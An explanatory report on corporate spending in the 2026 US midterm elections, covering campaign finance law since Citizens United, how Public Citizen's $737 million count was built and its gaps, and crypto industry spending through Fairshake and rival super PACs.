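# Corporate Spending on the 2026 US Midterm Elections by Crypto, AI and Online Betting Companies

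## How companies may spend money on US federal elections

US companies gave $737 million to political committees for the 2026 midterm elections, according to *Corporations Pour Record-Smashing $737 Million Into 2026 Midterms* (2026), which the consumer watchdog group Public Citizen released on 29 October, five days before the vote. The total is 60 percent more than companies gave in the whole 2024 presidential cycle and four times the previous midterm record. Cryptocurrency, online betting and Big Tech companies gave $391 million of it, according to Common Dreams' *Corporate Political Spending Hits $737 Million in 2026 Midterms* (2026).

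Midterms fall halfway through a president's term, when voters elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Spending is usually counted by election cycle, the two years that end with a federal election, so the 2026 cycle began on 1 January 2025. The $737 million went to groups that work alongside campaigns, under rules that date mostly from 2010. None of it could lawfully go to a candidate's own campaign.

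### The ban on gifts to candidates

Federal law has barred companies from giving to candidates for federal office since 1907, as Justice Souter noted in *Federal Election Commission v. Beaumont* (2003). The ban covers a company's own funds, known as its "treasury". The Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency to which federal political committees report their donors and spending, sets out the details in *Who can and can't contribute*, its guide for campaigns. The ban also applies to trade associations, nonprofit corporations and small incorporated businesses such as a family grocery, whose owner must use a personal account to give to a candidate. A company may not reimburse employees for their donations through bonuses. A limited liability company counts as a corporation if it files its taxes as one or has publicly traded shares. Otherwise the law treats it as a partnership, which may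 give to candidates within limits.

A company may, however, set up a political action committee (PAC), which can give limited sums to candidates. The money must come from individuals, chiefly the company's executives and shareholders, and the company can't add money from its treasury. These PACs are an older and smaller channel for corporate political money, and they account for little of the record spending in 2026.

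### Three decisions in 2010

Until 2010, companies could not use treasury money to urge a vote for or against a federal candidate, or even to pay for a broadcast that named one within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. In January 2008 this ban affected Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation. The group had made a film about Hillary Clinton, then a senator running in the Democratic presidential primaries, and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free on demand during the primary season. It sued the FEC because it feared civil and criminal penalties.

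On 21 January 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the whole ban in *Citizens United v. FEC*, although it could have considered only whether the law applied to this one film. According to the FEC's summary, the majority treated the ban as a ban on speech, so the government needed a compelling reason for it and a narrow rule to serve that reason. The majority rejected three possible reasons. The first, which an earlier decision had accepted, was that fortunes built up in corporate form could distort political debate. The majority answered that every speaker, including newspapers, pays for speech with money earned in the marketplace. The second was preventing corruption. The majority replied that independent expenditures, which support or oppose a named candidate without coordination with any campaign, "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption." This argument depends largely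 on the lack of coordination. The third was protecting shareholders who dislike a company's politics, but the majority thought they could settle that inside the company. The Court left the ban on corporate gifts to candidates in place and upheld the disclosure rules.

A company could now buy its own advertisements, but a committee that pooled money to buy them could still take only $5,000 a year from each person. SpeechNow.org, a group of individuals who wanted to pool their money for independent expenditures, challenged that limit. A district court sided with the government, reasoning that donors to such a group are not speaking themselves, and that "nominally independent" groups with close party ties had been well placed in 2004 to sell access to politicians. The federal appeals court in Washington disagreed on 26 March 2010. It held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending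 can't corrupt, neither can donations to a group that does nothing else. According to the FEC, the court ruled that such a group must still register and report its finances.

SpeechNow.org planned to take money only from individuals, so its case did not settle whether companies could give to such groups. The FEC decided that question in July 2010, when it told a committee named Commonsense Ten that it could accept unlimited sums from companies and unions. The FEC's *AO 2010-11* (2010) inferred this from two court rulings, neither of which was about corporate gifts to a committee. One allowed companies to spend without limit on their own, and the other allowed individuals to give without limit to independent groups. The Campaign Legal Center, which favors stricter campaign finance rules, pointed out that Congress had banned corporate gifts to federal PACs and that no court had struck that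 ban down.

For most of the years since, large companies made little use of this permission, and billionaires funded the new committees instead. In *The Corporate Spending Surge*, an essay for Public Citizen, Robert Weissman (2026) suggests that companies saw large, publicly disclosed gifts as risky because a candidate they opposed might take a harder line against them in response. This is a guess about motive, but it is consistent with the law having allowed such gifts for well over a decade before the surge.

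### Super PACs, hybrid PACs and affiliates

The committees that grew out of these decisions soon became known as super PACs. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It can take money from individuals, companies, unions and other committees. The FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs* lists four prohibited sources: foreign nationals, federal contractors, national banks and companies chartered by the federal government. A super PAC must report its donors and spending to the FEC.

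The no-coordination rule has exceptions. Campaign Legal Center's *From Dysfunctional to Destructive* (2025) lists FEC opinions that let candidates work with super PACs on paid door-to-door canvassing and on text messages that ask for donations. Canvassing is a large part of what campaigns do, and a super PAC can now work on it with a candidate while keeping its television advertising independent.

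A hybrid PAC has two bank accounts, which the FEC requires it to keep separate. One accepts limited contributions and can give limited amounts to candidates. The other works like a super PAC and accepts unlimited contributions. Companies may give treasury money only to this second account. The arrangement dates from *Carey v. FEC*, a district court ruling of August 2011.

An affiliate PAC is a committee funded by a larger super PAC, often to spend in one party's races or in one state. Legally, it is usually just another super PAC. Fairshake, the crypto industry's main committee, funds Defend American Jobs for Republican races and Protect Progress for Democratic ones, according to Citation Needed, an independent newsletter that tracks political money from crypto and AI. Fairshake is also a single-industry super PAC, meaning that it serves one industry's policy aims and backs candidates of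 either party. Separate affiliates are useful in primaries because Republican voters who see an advertisement from Defend American Jobs may not learn that the same donors are paying for advertisements in Democratic races.

### Nonprofits that can keep their donors secret

A company that does not want its name in an FEC filing can instead give to two kinds of nonprofit, each named after a section of the tax code. A 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organization, a category that includes civic leagues and political advocacy groups such as Citizens United. A 501(c)(6) is a business association. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026), a Public Citizen report, gives the US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include Meta, Microsoft and IBM, as the leading example.

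Either kind of nonprofit may buy advertisements about candidates or give to a super PAC, as long as electing people isn't its main activity, but neither may give its own corporate funds to a federal candidate. A nonprofit that pays for election advertisements has to report the spending to the FEC, along with certain contributors, but it generally doesn't have to name the people and companies that fund it. Nonprofits that spend on politics without having to name their donors are called "dark money groups". If such a group gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and public records don't show where the nonprofit got the money.

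Allies of both parties use 501(c)(4) groups. Axios' *The 2026 midterms spending explosion has begun* (2026) reports that a 501(c)(4) paid for a $2 million campaign against Senator Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Fairshake also has a linked 501(c)(4), the Cedar Innovation Foundation. Congress has not passed the bills that would require more disclosure, so outsiders cannot tell how much company money these groups hold.

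### One gift, three stages

Suppose an invented software company, Larkspur, sends $10 million from its treasury to a super PAC on 1 September 2026. The super PAC keeps $4 million and passes $6 million to an affiliate PAC. In October the affiliate spends $5 million on television advertisements against a Senate candidate and keeps the remaining $1 million.

Larkspur files nothing with the FEC. The super PAC lists the $10 million on Schedule A of its regular report, which covers money received, and names Larkspur as the donor. It lists the $6 million on Schedule B, which covers money paid out. The affiliate lists the same $6 million on its own Schedule A as a receipt from the super PAC, without naming Larkspur. It lists the advertisements on Schedule E, which covers independent expenditures. Transformer's *About This Tracker*, the methods page for a database of AI industry election money, draws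 on the same schedules.

Larkspur contributed $10 million, half of which was spent on broadcast ads. But the filings show $10 million in company contributions, $16 million in committee receipts and $5 million in independent expenditures, which add up to $31 million.

Figures for real election money can also count the same dollars more than once. Molly White, who writes *Citation Needed*, runs a database of crypto and AI election money. In October 2026, White put contributions from companies and people in the two industries at $526.6 million, the funds of committees focused on those industries at $352.2 million, and direct spending on federal elections at $182.6 million in *Tech Influence Watch*. Adding these figures would give a meaningless total of more than $1 billion. White warns that they "aren't additive" because they follow the same money from donor to committee to election.

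Subtracting one stage's total from the next doesn't work either. As of June, according to Citation Needed's *Money flow*, the tracked donors had given $387.1 million, of which $215.8 million went to the super PACs on White's list. The rest went to candidates, party committees and other super PACs. The tracked donors include individuals, who may give to candidates directly. The listed super PACs also had other donors, so they had raised $311.9 million in total, of which they had spent only $91.6 million for or against candidates.

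Public Citizen's $737 million figure covers the first stage, the money companies gave. Some of that money may still be in committee accounts long after the election.

### When the filings come out

Committees report on a fixed calendar. The dates below apply to PACs that file quarterly. The earlier quarterly dates come from ISPolitical's *Understanding FEC Filing Deadlines*, and the rest come from the FEC's *Pre- and Post-General Reports (2026)* and its notice for quarterly filers.

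| Report | Period it covers | Due |
|---|---|---|
| April quarterly | Through 31 March 2026 | 15 April 2026 |
| July quarterly | 1 April to 30 June | 15 July 2026 |
| October quarterly | 1 July to 30 September | 15 October 2026 |
| Pre-general | 1 to 14 October | 22 October 2026 |
| Post-general | 15 October to 23 November | 3 December 2026 |
| Year-end | 24 November to 31 December | 31 January 2027 |

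Some committees file monthly instead, with reports due on the 20th, but pre-general and post-general reports replace the November and December ones. A super PAC has to report independent expenditures within 48 hours once its spending on a given election reaches $10,000, and from 15 October to 1 November the deadline shortened to 24 hours, according to ISPolitical's *When Are the FEC Filing Deadlines?*.

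Voters could therefore see late advertising almost at once, but not who had paid for it. If Larkspur had made its gift on 15 October, the super PAC would not have had to name the company until 3 December, a month after the polls closed. A quarterly filer that spent nothing on the general election between 1 and 14 October could skip the pre-general report, so it could also wait until December to name its donors from those two weeks. Public Citizen's 29 October count therefore can't include gifts that committees received after 14 October, and a total for the full cycle won't be available until the year-end reports are filed.

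### State races

The FEC oversees federal elections. A PAC can keep a separate account for state and local races, and the FEC says such an account "generally has no reporting obligations with the FEC." Committees that work only on races for governor or state legislature usually file with a state agency or, as political organizations under the tax code, with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Twenty-one states ban corporate contributions to candidates, much as federal law does. In other states, a company may be able to contribute directly to a state candidate.

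This matters for the 2026 totals because AI and betting companies care a great deal about state law. Claypool notes that the federal figures leave out $65 million that Meta put toward state-level super PACs. The federal figures can also include money spent on state races. Win for America, the betting industry's super PAC, reports to the FEC, but Claypool cites press accounts that it would concentrate on state legislative races and pass funds to state-focused committees such as Win for Pennsylvania. The $39 million that FanDuel and DraftKings had given it by the end of March counts as federal election money even if some of it is spent on state races.

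## How Public Citizen counted corporate spending, from $517 million to $737 million

The $737 million total was the third that Public Citizen published during the 2026 campaign. Its June report counted $517 million in gifts through 31 March. *Corporate Money in the 2026 Midterms Surges to $650 Million*, published on 27 August, counted $646 million, with filings through 30 June. The October report added the last filings due before the vote.

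Public Citizen is a nonprofit with more than a million members and supporters. It lobbies, sues and publishes research on subjects such as drug safety, workplace hazards and campaign finance. It openly campaigns against corporate election money, and its website carries a petition to overturn *Citizens United*. Rick Claypool, the research director who compiles the count, ends the June report by endorsing a bill to abolish super PACs and a constitutional amendment to reverse the ruling. A large total helps the group's campaign, but Claypool works from public filings, so anyone can check the count, and its biggest gaps make the total too small.

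### From FEC filings to a total

Claypool starts with the money that super PACs and hybrid PACs have reported receiving since 1 January 2025. The FEC's records group companies with unions and nonprofits as "organizations", so he picks out the for-profit companies by hand. He keeps gifts of $5,000 or more, removes duplicates and assigns the companies to industries. For the cycles from 2010 to 2024, he uses data from OpenSecrets, a nonpartisan group that compiles campaign finance records.

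This method avoids the double counting described earlier. Larkspur's hypothetical $10 million gift would be counted once, when the super PAC reported it. The $6 million that the super PAC passed to its affiliate wouldn't be counted, because a super PAC isn't a for-profit company, and the affiliate's spending on advertisements wouldn't be either. Removing duplicates also matters because committees have reported some cryptocurrency gifts two or even three times, according to Tech Influence Watch's *Frequently asked questions*, a page about Molly White's database.

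Ten crypto, AI and betting companies gave $262 million through March, half of what all companies gave, so including a few thousand gifts below the $5,000 threshold would barely change the total.

Deciding what counts as a company is harder. Claypool's list of large donors to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, includes $1.5 million from EWB Services LLC, which he labels an "Individual / Family Spending Vehicle". Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss, who founded the crypto exchange Gemini, put $21.3 million into their own super PAC through Winklevoss Capital Fund LLC. Both sums count as corporate money, though they would not if the same people had given from personal accounts.

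### Is it a record?

Public Citizen's figures for each cycle since *Citizens United* are as follows.

| Election cycle | Company gifts to super PACs and hybrid PACs |
|---|---|
| 2010 (midterm) | $12.8 million |
| 2012 (presidential) | $84.9 million |
| 2014 (midterm) | $31.9 million |
| 2016 (presidential) | $117.9 million |
| 2018 (midterm) | $71.7 million |
| 2020 (presidential) | $111.4 million |
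| 2022 (midterm) | $184.1 million |
| 2024 (presidential) | $461.5 million |
| 2026, through 31 March | $517.5 million |
| 2026, through 30 June | $646 million |
| 2026, through mid-October | $737 million |

The 2010 figure is low partly because the FEC did not tell committees until July of that year that they could take company money. In 2014 and 2018, company contributions fell by more than a third from the previous presidential cycle. The 2022 midterms broke that pattern, and 2026 broke it by a much wider margin.

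The percentages in Public Citizen's three announcements are accurate. The March, June and October totals are 12, 40 and 60 percent above the 2024 figure, and the October total is four times the 2022 figure. With the October figure included, companies have given $1.81 billion since 2010, 41 percent of it in the 2026 cycle. Public Citizen gives 40 percent of $1.8 billion. The June report has one small error. Its stated total of $1.58 billion is about $13 million less than the sum of the yearly figures. Claypool seems to have left out the 2010 amount, which matches the gap.

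An older Public Citizen count gives a similar total for the early years. In January 2020, Common Dreams (2020) reported the group's finding that more than 2,200 companies had given $313 million since the ruling. The rows for 2010 to 2018 add up to $319 million.

Comparing a partial 2026 total with the full 2024 total understates the growth. Public Citizen had counted $248 million in corporate election money by August 2024 (The Washington Times, 2024) and $646 million, 2.6 times as much, at about the same stage of the 2026 cycle. The 2024 figure nearly doubled by the end of the cycle. The 2026 figure grew by only 14 percent between the August and October reports, but filings covering the last weeks of the campaign could still raise it.

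The October total is a record even after adjusting for inflation. If prices rose 4 percent a year between the two elections, the 2024 total of $461.5 million would be worth about $500 million in 2026, and the October total is 48 percent higher than that. The March total is less than 4 percent higher, so the record claimed in June was much weaker in real terms than it looked. Adjusting for inflation also lowers this cycle's share of all corporate money since 2010 from the claimed 40 percent to about 36 percent, because consumer prices have risen by roughly half since then.

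### The share from crypto, AI and betting

In all three counts, more than half of the money came from crypto companies, AI and Big Tech companies, and online betting companies.

| Count reaches | All companies | The three industries | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | $517 million | $294 million | 57 percent |
| 30 June 2026 | $646 million | $344 million | 53 percent |
| Mid-October 2026 | $737 million | $391 million | 53 percent |

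The three industries' share fell between April and June because they supplied only about $50 million of the $129 million that companies added. Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026), the press release for the August count, lists the main recipients of the new money as the betting industry's Win for America, the Koch-linked group Americans for Prosperity, and MAGA Inc. The three industries account for the largest part of the record total, but corporate giving would have been unusually high for a midterm even without them. By October, companies outside the three industries had given $346 million, nearly twice what all companies gave in 2022.

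Through March, crypto companies had given $189 million, AI and Big Tech companies $60 million and betting companies $46 million. Through June, the AI and Big Tech figure was $62 million and the betting figure $76 million, which leaves about $206 million for crypto. The betting total rose by about two-thirds in one quarter, while disclosed giving by AI and Big Tech companies hardly changed. Between the August and October counts, the three industries' combined total rose by $47 million.

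The split between industries is less reliable than the combined figure. Of the $60 million from AI and Big Tech through March, $50 million came from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in both AI and crypto. Claypool counts this money as AI spending because it went to Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC. That is sensible, but counting it as crypto money would cut the AI and Big Tech figure to about $10 million and raise the crypto figure to $239 million. Another donor, Tools for Humanity, is labeled "AI / Crypto". Claypool also makes at least one clear mistake, listing Marathon Digital Holdings, a bitcoin mining company that gave $1 million, under fossil fuels. Moving a company between AI and crypto doesn't change the combined total, and errors like the Marathon one are too small to matter much.

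A different measure also shows crypto's rise. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) examines the 40 largest donors in each midterm since *Citizens United*. Crypto has surged among these donors, while organized labor has disappeared from the list. Brunet wrote the analysis for the Brennan Center for Justice, which favors stricter campaign finance rules.

### Money given is not yet money spent

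Public Citizen reached the $517 million by counting gifts to committees, whatever the committees later did with the money. Reuters' *The New Kingmakers*, published on 20 August 2026, instead describes the figure as money that companies had spent "on the 2026 U.S. House and Senate races". Public Citizen makes the two easy to confuse by using "contributions" and "spending" interchangeably, sometimes in the same headline.

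The difference matters because most of the betting companies' money had little to do with Congress. According to the same Reuters article, they had given more than $72 million and were steering most of it to state races through two affiliate PACs.

Americans for Financial Reform (2026), a coalition that supports tighter financial regulation, found that crypto and AI PACs had raised $274 million by the end of June and had yet to spend most of it. Fairshake began the year with $193 million and had about $130 million left when Reuters published its report.

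The complaint that companies had given money without spending it was much stronger in August than in November, at least for crypto. The committees that White tracks had spent $182.6 million on federal elections by mid-October. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) puts the total by election day at $249.5 million, with $170.5 million from crypto PACs and $79 million from AI PACs. Her post-election analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), puts Fairshake's part at $154.5 million.

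Some of the money spent in 2026 doesn't appear in the 2026 count. White reported in *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics* that, when the expanded database launched in June, the crypto and AI committees in it had $70.5 million carried over from the previous cycle. Any company gifts in that sum belong to Public Citizen's 2024 total, even if the committees used them to buy advertisements in 2026. Subtracting unspent funds from $737 million therefore can't show how much company money reached voters.

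Public Citizen counts some gifts as midterm spending even though their purpose is unclear. About 19 percent of the October total went to MAGA Inc., according to Common Dreams, although Trump was not on the ballot. The count includes $5 million that Tools for Humanity gave the group days before Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Donors may have hoped the money would help Republicans in the midterms, or they may have wanted the president's goodwill.

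### What the count leaves out

The largest omission is money that executives and investors give in their own names. *Billionaires have already poured $433 million into the 2026 midterms* (Lake, 2026) reports a count by Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group, based on FEC data through 1 March. The $433 million is not far below Public Citizen's total for all companies through the end of that month. Some of these billionaires own or run companies in Public Citizen's count, and a founder can use personal money to pursue the same policy as the company.

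This affects the three industries unequally. Through March, companies gave all of the $43 million that Win for America received, but only two-thirds of Leading the Future's $75.1 million and about 60 percent of Fairshake's $135 million. Public Citizen's count therefore includes nearly all of the betting industry's federal money but omits much of the AI industry's. In August, a person familiar with Leading the Future's finances told Reuters that it had raised $140 million, almost double its March figure. Public Citizen's figure for AI and Big Tech rose by $2 million over the second quarter. Some of the $140 million may have arrived after June, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the growth came from donors the count excludes.

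The count also leaves out gifts to dark money groups. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has given at least $40 million to one such group, Public First Action. A spokesman told Reuters that about half of the nonprofit's funds go toward elections through two PACs. Limiting the count to for-profit companies would exclude the nonprofit's gifts to those PACs.

Nobody knows how much other company money takes this route. *The DISCLOSE Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's office of a bill to require more disclosure, puts dark money in the 2024 elections at more than $1.9 billion. This is four times the company gifts that Public Citizen counted for that cycle, but it includes money from individuals and other donors, so it is only an upper limit on what companies could have hidden. Spending by trade associations, which Public Citizen's current count leaves out,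 is a firmer guide to the scale. Public Citizen's 2020 study found that 30 of them had spent $226 million on elections, which would have raised the total for disclosed company gifts by 72 percent if included.

Meta gave $65 million to state committees, more than the $62 million that Public Citizen counted from all AI and Big Tech companies at the federal level through June. Public Citizen's count includes betting companies' money for state races but excludes Meta's, solely because the betting committees file federally and Meta's file with states. The federal figures are therefore a poor basis for comparing the two industries.

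Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) added up gifts by AI companies, their executives and their investors to the industry's super PACs and dark money groups. The total was more than $180 million by late September, about three times Public Citizen's June figure for AI and Big Tech. The later date explains some of the difference, but most of it probably comes from including gifts from individuals and gifts to nonprofits.

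### Tech Influence Watch, a broader count

White's Tech Influence Watch comes closest to a rival count for crypto and AI, although it doesn't cover betting. Public Citizen counted what companies gave to super PACs and hybrid PACs. Tech Influence Watch uses the same FEC filings to track where the two industries' money goes, so it includes gifts from executives, senior employees and major investors as well as companies, and gifts to candidates and parties as well as super PACs.

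The site covers only federal elections and mostly leaves out dark money. White excludes state races because each state runs its own disclosure system, and reconciling all 50 is too much work for one researcher. The database includes large technology companies such as Google and Oracle because they are active in AI or crypto.

By June, White's total for crypto and AI had passed $400 million, while Public Citizen's figures for the two industries came to about $268 million at the end of that month. Elon Musk, with $85.2 million, and Jeff Yass, a TikTok investor, with $83.8 million, more than account for the difference. White's mid-October total of $526.6 million was also well above Public Citizen's $391 million, even though Public Citizen's total included betting.

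White's approach catches money that Public Citizen's misses, but it depends more on judgment, as White acknowledges. The site includes individuals when their gifts "appear connected to their role in the industry". Musk, for example, owns an AI business but also has interests in rockets and cars and strong views on many other subjects, so it is hard to say how much of his giving is AI money. White argues that the personal giving of an industry's richest people is a large part of its influence, even when the money goes to an ordinary party committee. Including these gifts is reasonable for tracing influence, but Public Citizen's narrower rule is better for measuring what companies themselves did, and it leaves less room for argument about motives.

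The two databases agree almost exactly on some donors. Public Citizen counted $38.6 million from the exchange Crypto.com through March, and White counted $38.7 million in June. They differ widely on Andreessen Horowitz, for which Public Citizen counted about $52 million and White about $93.5 million. Later gifts and personal gifts may explain part of this difference. But Reuters found that the firm itself had given more than $81 million, including at least $23.8 million to Fairshake. Claypool's table shows no gift from the firm to Fairshake, and he suggests that the firm had shifted its priorities from crypto to AI. Unless the Fairshake money came after 31 March, Claypool's June report missed one of the largest corporate gifts of the cycle, and the firm had not turned away from crypto as sharply as he thought.

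### Corporate money next to all election money

AdImpact, a research firm that tracks political advertising, forecast that advertisements for the 2026 midterms would total $11.6 billion, according to Reuters. That includes money from donors of every kind, such as billionaires, labor groups and social causes. The $737 million from companies equals about 6 percent of this sum. The comparison is rough, because committees also pay for staff and canvassing and may keep some of the money, but it shows that corporate gifts to super PACs are a small part of what Americans spend on elections.

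Congressional candidates raised about $1.5 billion in 2025, and political parties received $834.1 million, according to the FEC's *Statistical Summary of 12-Month Campaign Activity of the 2025-2026 Election Cycle* (2026). Companies gave half the candidates' total over a period of more than 21 months.

A super PAC can put tens of millions of dollars into one state, so its money can matter more in a single race than its share of the national total would indicate. Corporate money is also growing faster than that total. AdImpact's forecast is less than 4 percent above the $11.2 billion it recorded for the 2024 cycle, while the company gifts in Public Citizen's count rose by 60 percent over the same two years.

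## Crypto companies, Fairshake and the Ohio Senate races

Crypto companies supplied more than a third of the corporate money that Public Citizen counted through March 2026. They also developed the method that AI and betting companies later copied. Under this method, a few companies fund one super PAC, which backs friendly candidates in both parties, attacks a handful of critics and runs advertisements that seldom mention the industry. Fairshake first used this method on a large scale in the 2024 elections.

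### How Fairshake worked in 2024

The industry turned to elections after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stocks and other investments, pursued many crypto companies for breaking its rules. The SEC's campaign followed the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX in 2022. *Crypto blitzes midterms with $176 million to support allies* (Kopecki, 2026), a Reuters article, cites a Georgetown University study that found more than $6 billion in SEC penalties across 98 cases. Companies complained that the agency was making policy through lawsuits instead of writing clear rules.

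In response, Faryar Shirzad, the chief policy officer of the crypto exchange Coinbase, designed Fairshake and Stand With Crypto, which both began work in 2023. Stand With Crypto is a nonprofit that grades politicians on their support for the industry and doesn't have to name its donors. Fairshake's largest donors were Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. Because it had so few donors and they shared one aim, Fairshake could ignore every other issue that divides the parties.

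Industry strategists told Kopecki that they look for candidates who have a good chance of winning and can help once they reach Congress. Those candidates included Democrats in 2024, when Fairshake's network spent about $10 million each to help Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona win their Senate races. Slotkin's Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, had once dismissed bitcoin as a tool for criminals but had since come to support it. He complained that moving from an F to an A on Stand With Crypto's scorecard seemed to cost $3 million.

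The advertisements usually concern subjects such as taxes or immigration, which are more likely to move votes because few people choose a senator based on their views on crypto. The industry's intended audience is politicians, who know who paid for the advertisements. A member of Congress who watches a colleague lose after $40 million of hostile advertising has a reason not to oppose the industry, and Fairshake needs only an occasional defeat like this to keep the threat credible.

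Smaller sums can matter in special elections, which attract less money. *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend* (White, 2026) describes two Florida races in 2025. Crypto super PACs spent $1.67 million to support Randy Fine, almost half of all independent expenditures in his race, and more than $500,000 to support Jimmy Patronis. Both Republicans won and then voted for the industry's two main bills. White treats the votes as a quick return on the money, but Fine and Patronis would probably have voted the same way without it, because Republicans overwhelmingly supported those bills.

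A Virginia race the same year is a better example. Gerry Connolly, a Democratic congressman who had criticized President Trump's crypto dealings, died in office. Crypto super PACs spent $1 million in the Democratic primary for his seat to support James Walkinshaw, a former Connolly aide who had welcomed crypto on his campaign website. Walkinshaw won the primary, which effectively decided who would hold the seat because the district is safely Democratic.

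### Why the totals for 2024 differ

Published totals for crypto's 2024 campaign range from $119 million to $196 million, mainly because they measure different stages of the same money.

The lowest figure comes from Public Citizen's August 2024 count, which covers donations from crypto companies up to that summer. Those donations made up almost half of all the company money the group had found by then. Claypool now puts crypto companies' donations for the whole cycle at more than $170 million. The two figures are compatible because the second covers more months.

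White's figure of $130 million ($132.9 million before rounding) is what crypto super PACs spent for or against candidates for 67 House and Senate seats. It is lower than the $170 million because the committees did not spend everything they received. Fairshake alone had $64 million left for the next cycle.

Kopecki reports that Fairshake spent $196 million in the 2024 cycle, more than White counts for all crypto super PACs together. Kopecki's figure probably includes everything Fairshake paid out, including transfers to its affiliates. In its 2026 filings, Fairshake reported $169.5 million in payments through 14 October, but $139 million of that went to affiliates and only $19.4 million to its own independent expenditures, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Estimates $176 Million in U.S. Crypto Midterm Spending* (2026).

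Crypto companies' spending on races rose 28 percent between the 2024 and 2026 cycles, from $132.9 million to $170.5 million. Early in 2026 White wrote that crypto had put $288 million toward the midterms, more than double the $130 million it spent in 2024, but the $288 million includes unspent money.

### The donors and committees of 2026

Four donors gave $149 million of the $189 million that Public Citizen counted from crypto companies through March. The table also includes Cantor Fitzgerald, a Wall Street firm that Claypool lists among the crypto donors.

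| Donor | Gifts through March 2026 | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple | $49.6 million | Fairshake and affiliates, $48.5 million |
| Crypto.com | $38.6 million | MAGA Inc., $35 million |
| Coinbase | $35.2 million | Fairshake, $33 million |
| Winklevoss companies | $25.7 million | Digital Freedom Fund, $21.3 million |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $10 million | Fellowship PAC, $10 million |

Coinbase also made smaller gifts to groups on both sides, which can help a company stay on good terms with both parties. It gave $500,000 to each of four party-aligned super PACs, one for each party in each chamber of Congress.

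Fairshake held $193 million at the start of 2026, made up of $64 million left from 2024 and $129 million in new gifts. White's list of its donors helps settle whether Claypool missed a large gift from Andreessen Horowitz. White listed $24 million from that firm, $56 million from Coinbase and $48 million from Ripple. Claypool's table has the same amount for Ripple but $23 million less for Coinbase.

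White is probably right. The three gifts on his list add up to $128 million, almost exactly what Fairshake had raised by then. He published the list about eight months before the election, so the Andreessen Horowitz money arrived before Claypool's cutoff. Claypool may have removed some genuine gifts when he removed duplicates. If so, his June report left out about $47 million, and companies supplied nearly all of Fairshake's money, not the 60 percent he calculated. The August count probably had the same gap, because its crypto total was only about $17 million higher.

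Some of Fairshake's 2024 donors wanted a more openly Republican campaign. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss had given Fairshake $5 million for that election. For 2026 they gave it nothing and set up the Digital Freedom Fund, which promises to help Trump make the United States "the crypto capital of the world." The crypto exchange Kraken also switched, giving the new fund $1 million. The fund had spent $9 million supporting and opposing candidates by 11 November, according to PaidForPolitics' *Crypto* (2026), a page that adds up FEC filings. That is less than half of what it had received by March.

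In September 2025, the Fellowship PAC announced that it had more than $100 million for candidates who favored crypto, but its first filing, which covered the period to the end of 2025, showed no income and no cash. By the end of March it had reported $11 million, including $10 million from Cantor Fitzgerald. Cantor Fitzgerald is the banker for Tether, which issues a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and Tether's top lobbyist reportedly runs the PAC. Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, used to lead Cantor Fitzgerald, and his sons now run it. PaidForPolitics shows only $4.5 million in spending by the PAC on federal races. Some of the promised money could have gone to groups that don't disclose it, but there is no public sign of most of the $100 million.

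A third new committee, First Principles Digital, has ties to Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, the industry's most prominent supporter in Congress. It promised to spend several million dollars supporting Rogers, who was running for the Senate in Michigan again after an earlier loss. It spent about $810,000, and Rogers lost.

Fairshake remained far larger than these rivals. After a defeat in Congress, it shifted its Senate spending toward Republicans but continued to support House candidates from both parties.

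### What the industry had won and what it still wanted

The industry's biggest success was the Genius Act of 2025, which both parties supported. It was the first federal law on stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Trump administration also dropped the Biden administration's hostile approach to the industry, and the number of members of Congress with an A grade from Stand With Crypto grew from 96 to 332. Coinbase backs the group, so its grades show how many members the industry considers friendly, but not how those members would vote on a difficult bill.

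Crypto companies wanted a second law, the Clarity Act, even more. Existing law leaves it unclear whether many crypto tokens are securities, like company shares, or commodities, like gold or wheat, and therefore which agency is in charge of them. According to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site Amendment, the bill would divide oversight between the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A token could start under the SEC and move to the CFTC once its network qualified as "mature." Crypto exchanges, brokers and dealers would have to register and keep customers' assets separate from their own. Some decentralized finance services, which run on software without a central company, would be exempt.

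Companies want these rules in a statute because agency policy can change with the president. JPMorgan analysts warned that a later administration could reverse what regulators had done for crypto under Trump. Trump's successor may also have less financial reason to support the industry than Trump, whose family made about $2.3 billion from crypto ventures between mid-2024 and April 2026, according to a Reuters investigation.

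Those ventures helped to block the bill. The House had passed it, but on 15 September 2026 a Senate motion to begin debate, which needed 60 votes, failed by 49 to 50. Lang (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Analysis-Crypto donors navigate mid-term spending dilemma after Senate bill defeat*, that all the Democrats and a handful of Republicans voted no. Democrats had won many changes to the bill but wanted tighter limits on crypto dealings by officeholders. Mark Warner of Virginia and Cory Booker of New Jersey, two Democrats whom the industry saw as allies, said they opposed it for this reason.

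The industry has put so much effort into Democrats because of the 60-vote requirement. Republicans held 53 seats, so even if united, they needed seven more votes. After the vote, crypto executives disagreed about whether to punish Democrats or protect relationships that had taken years to build. Attacking Warner and Booker looked pointless, since both were in fairly safe races and would remain on committees that handle crypto.

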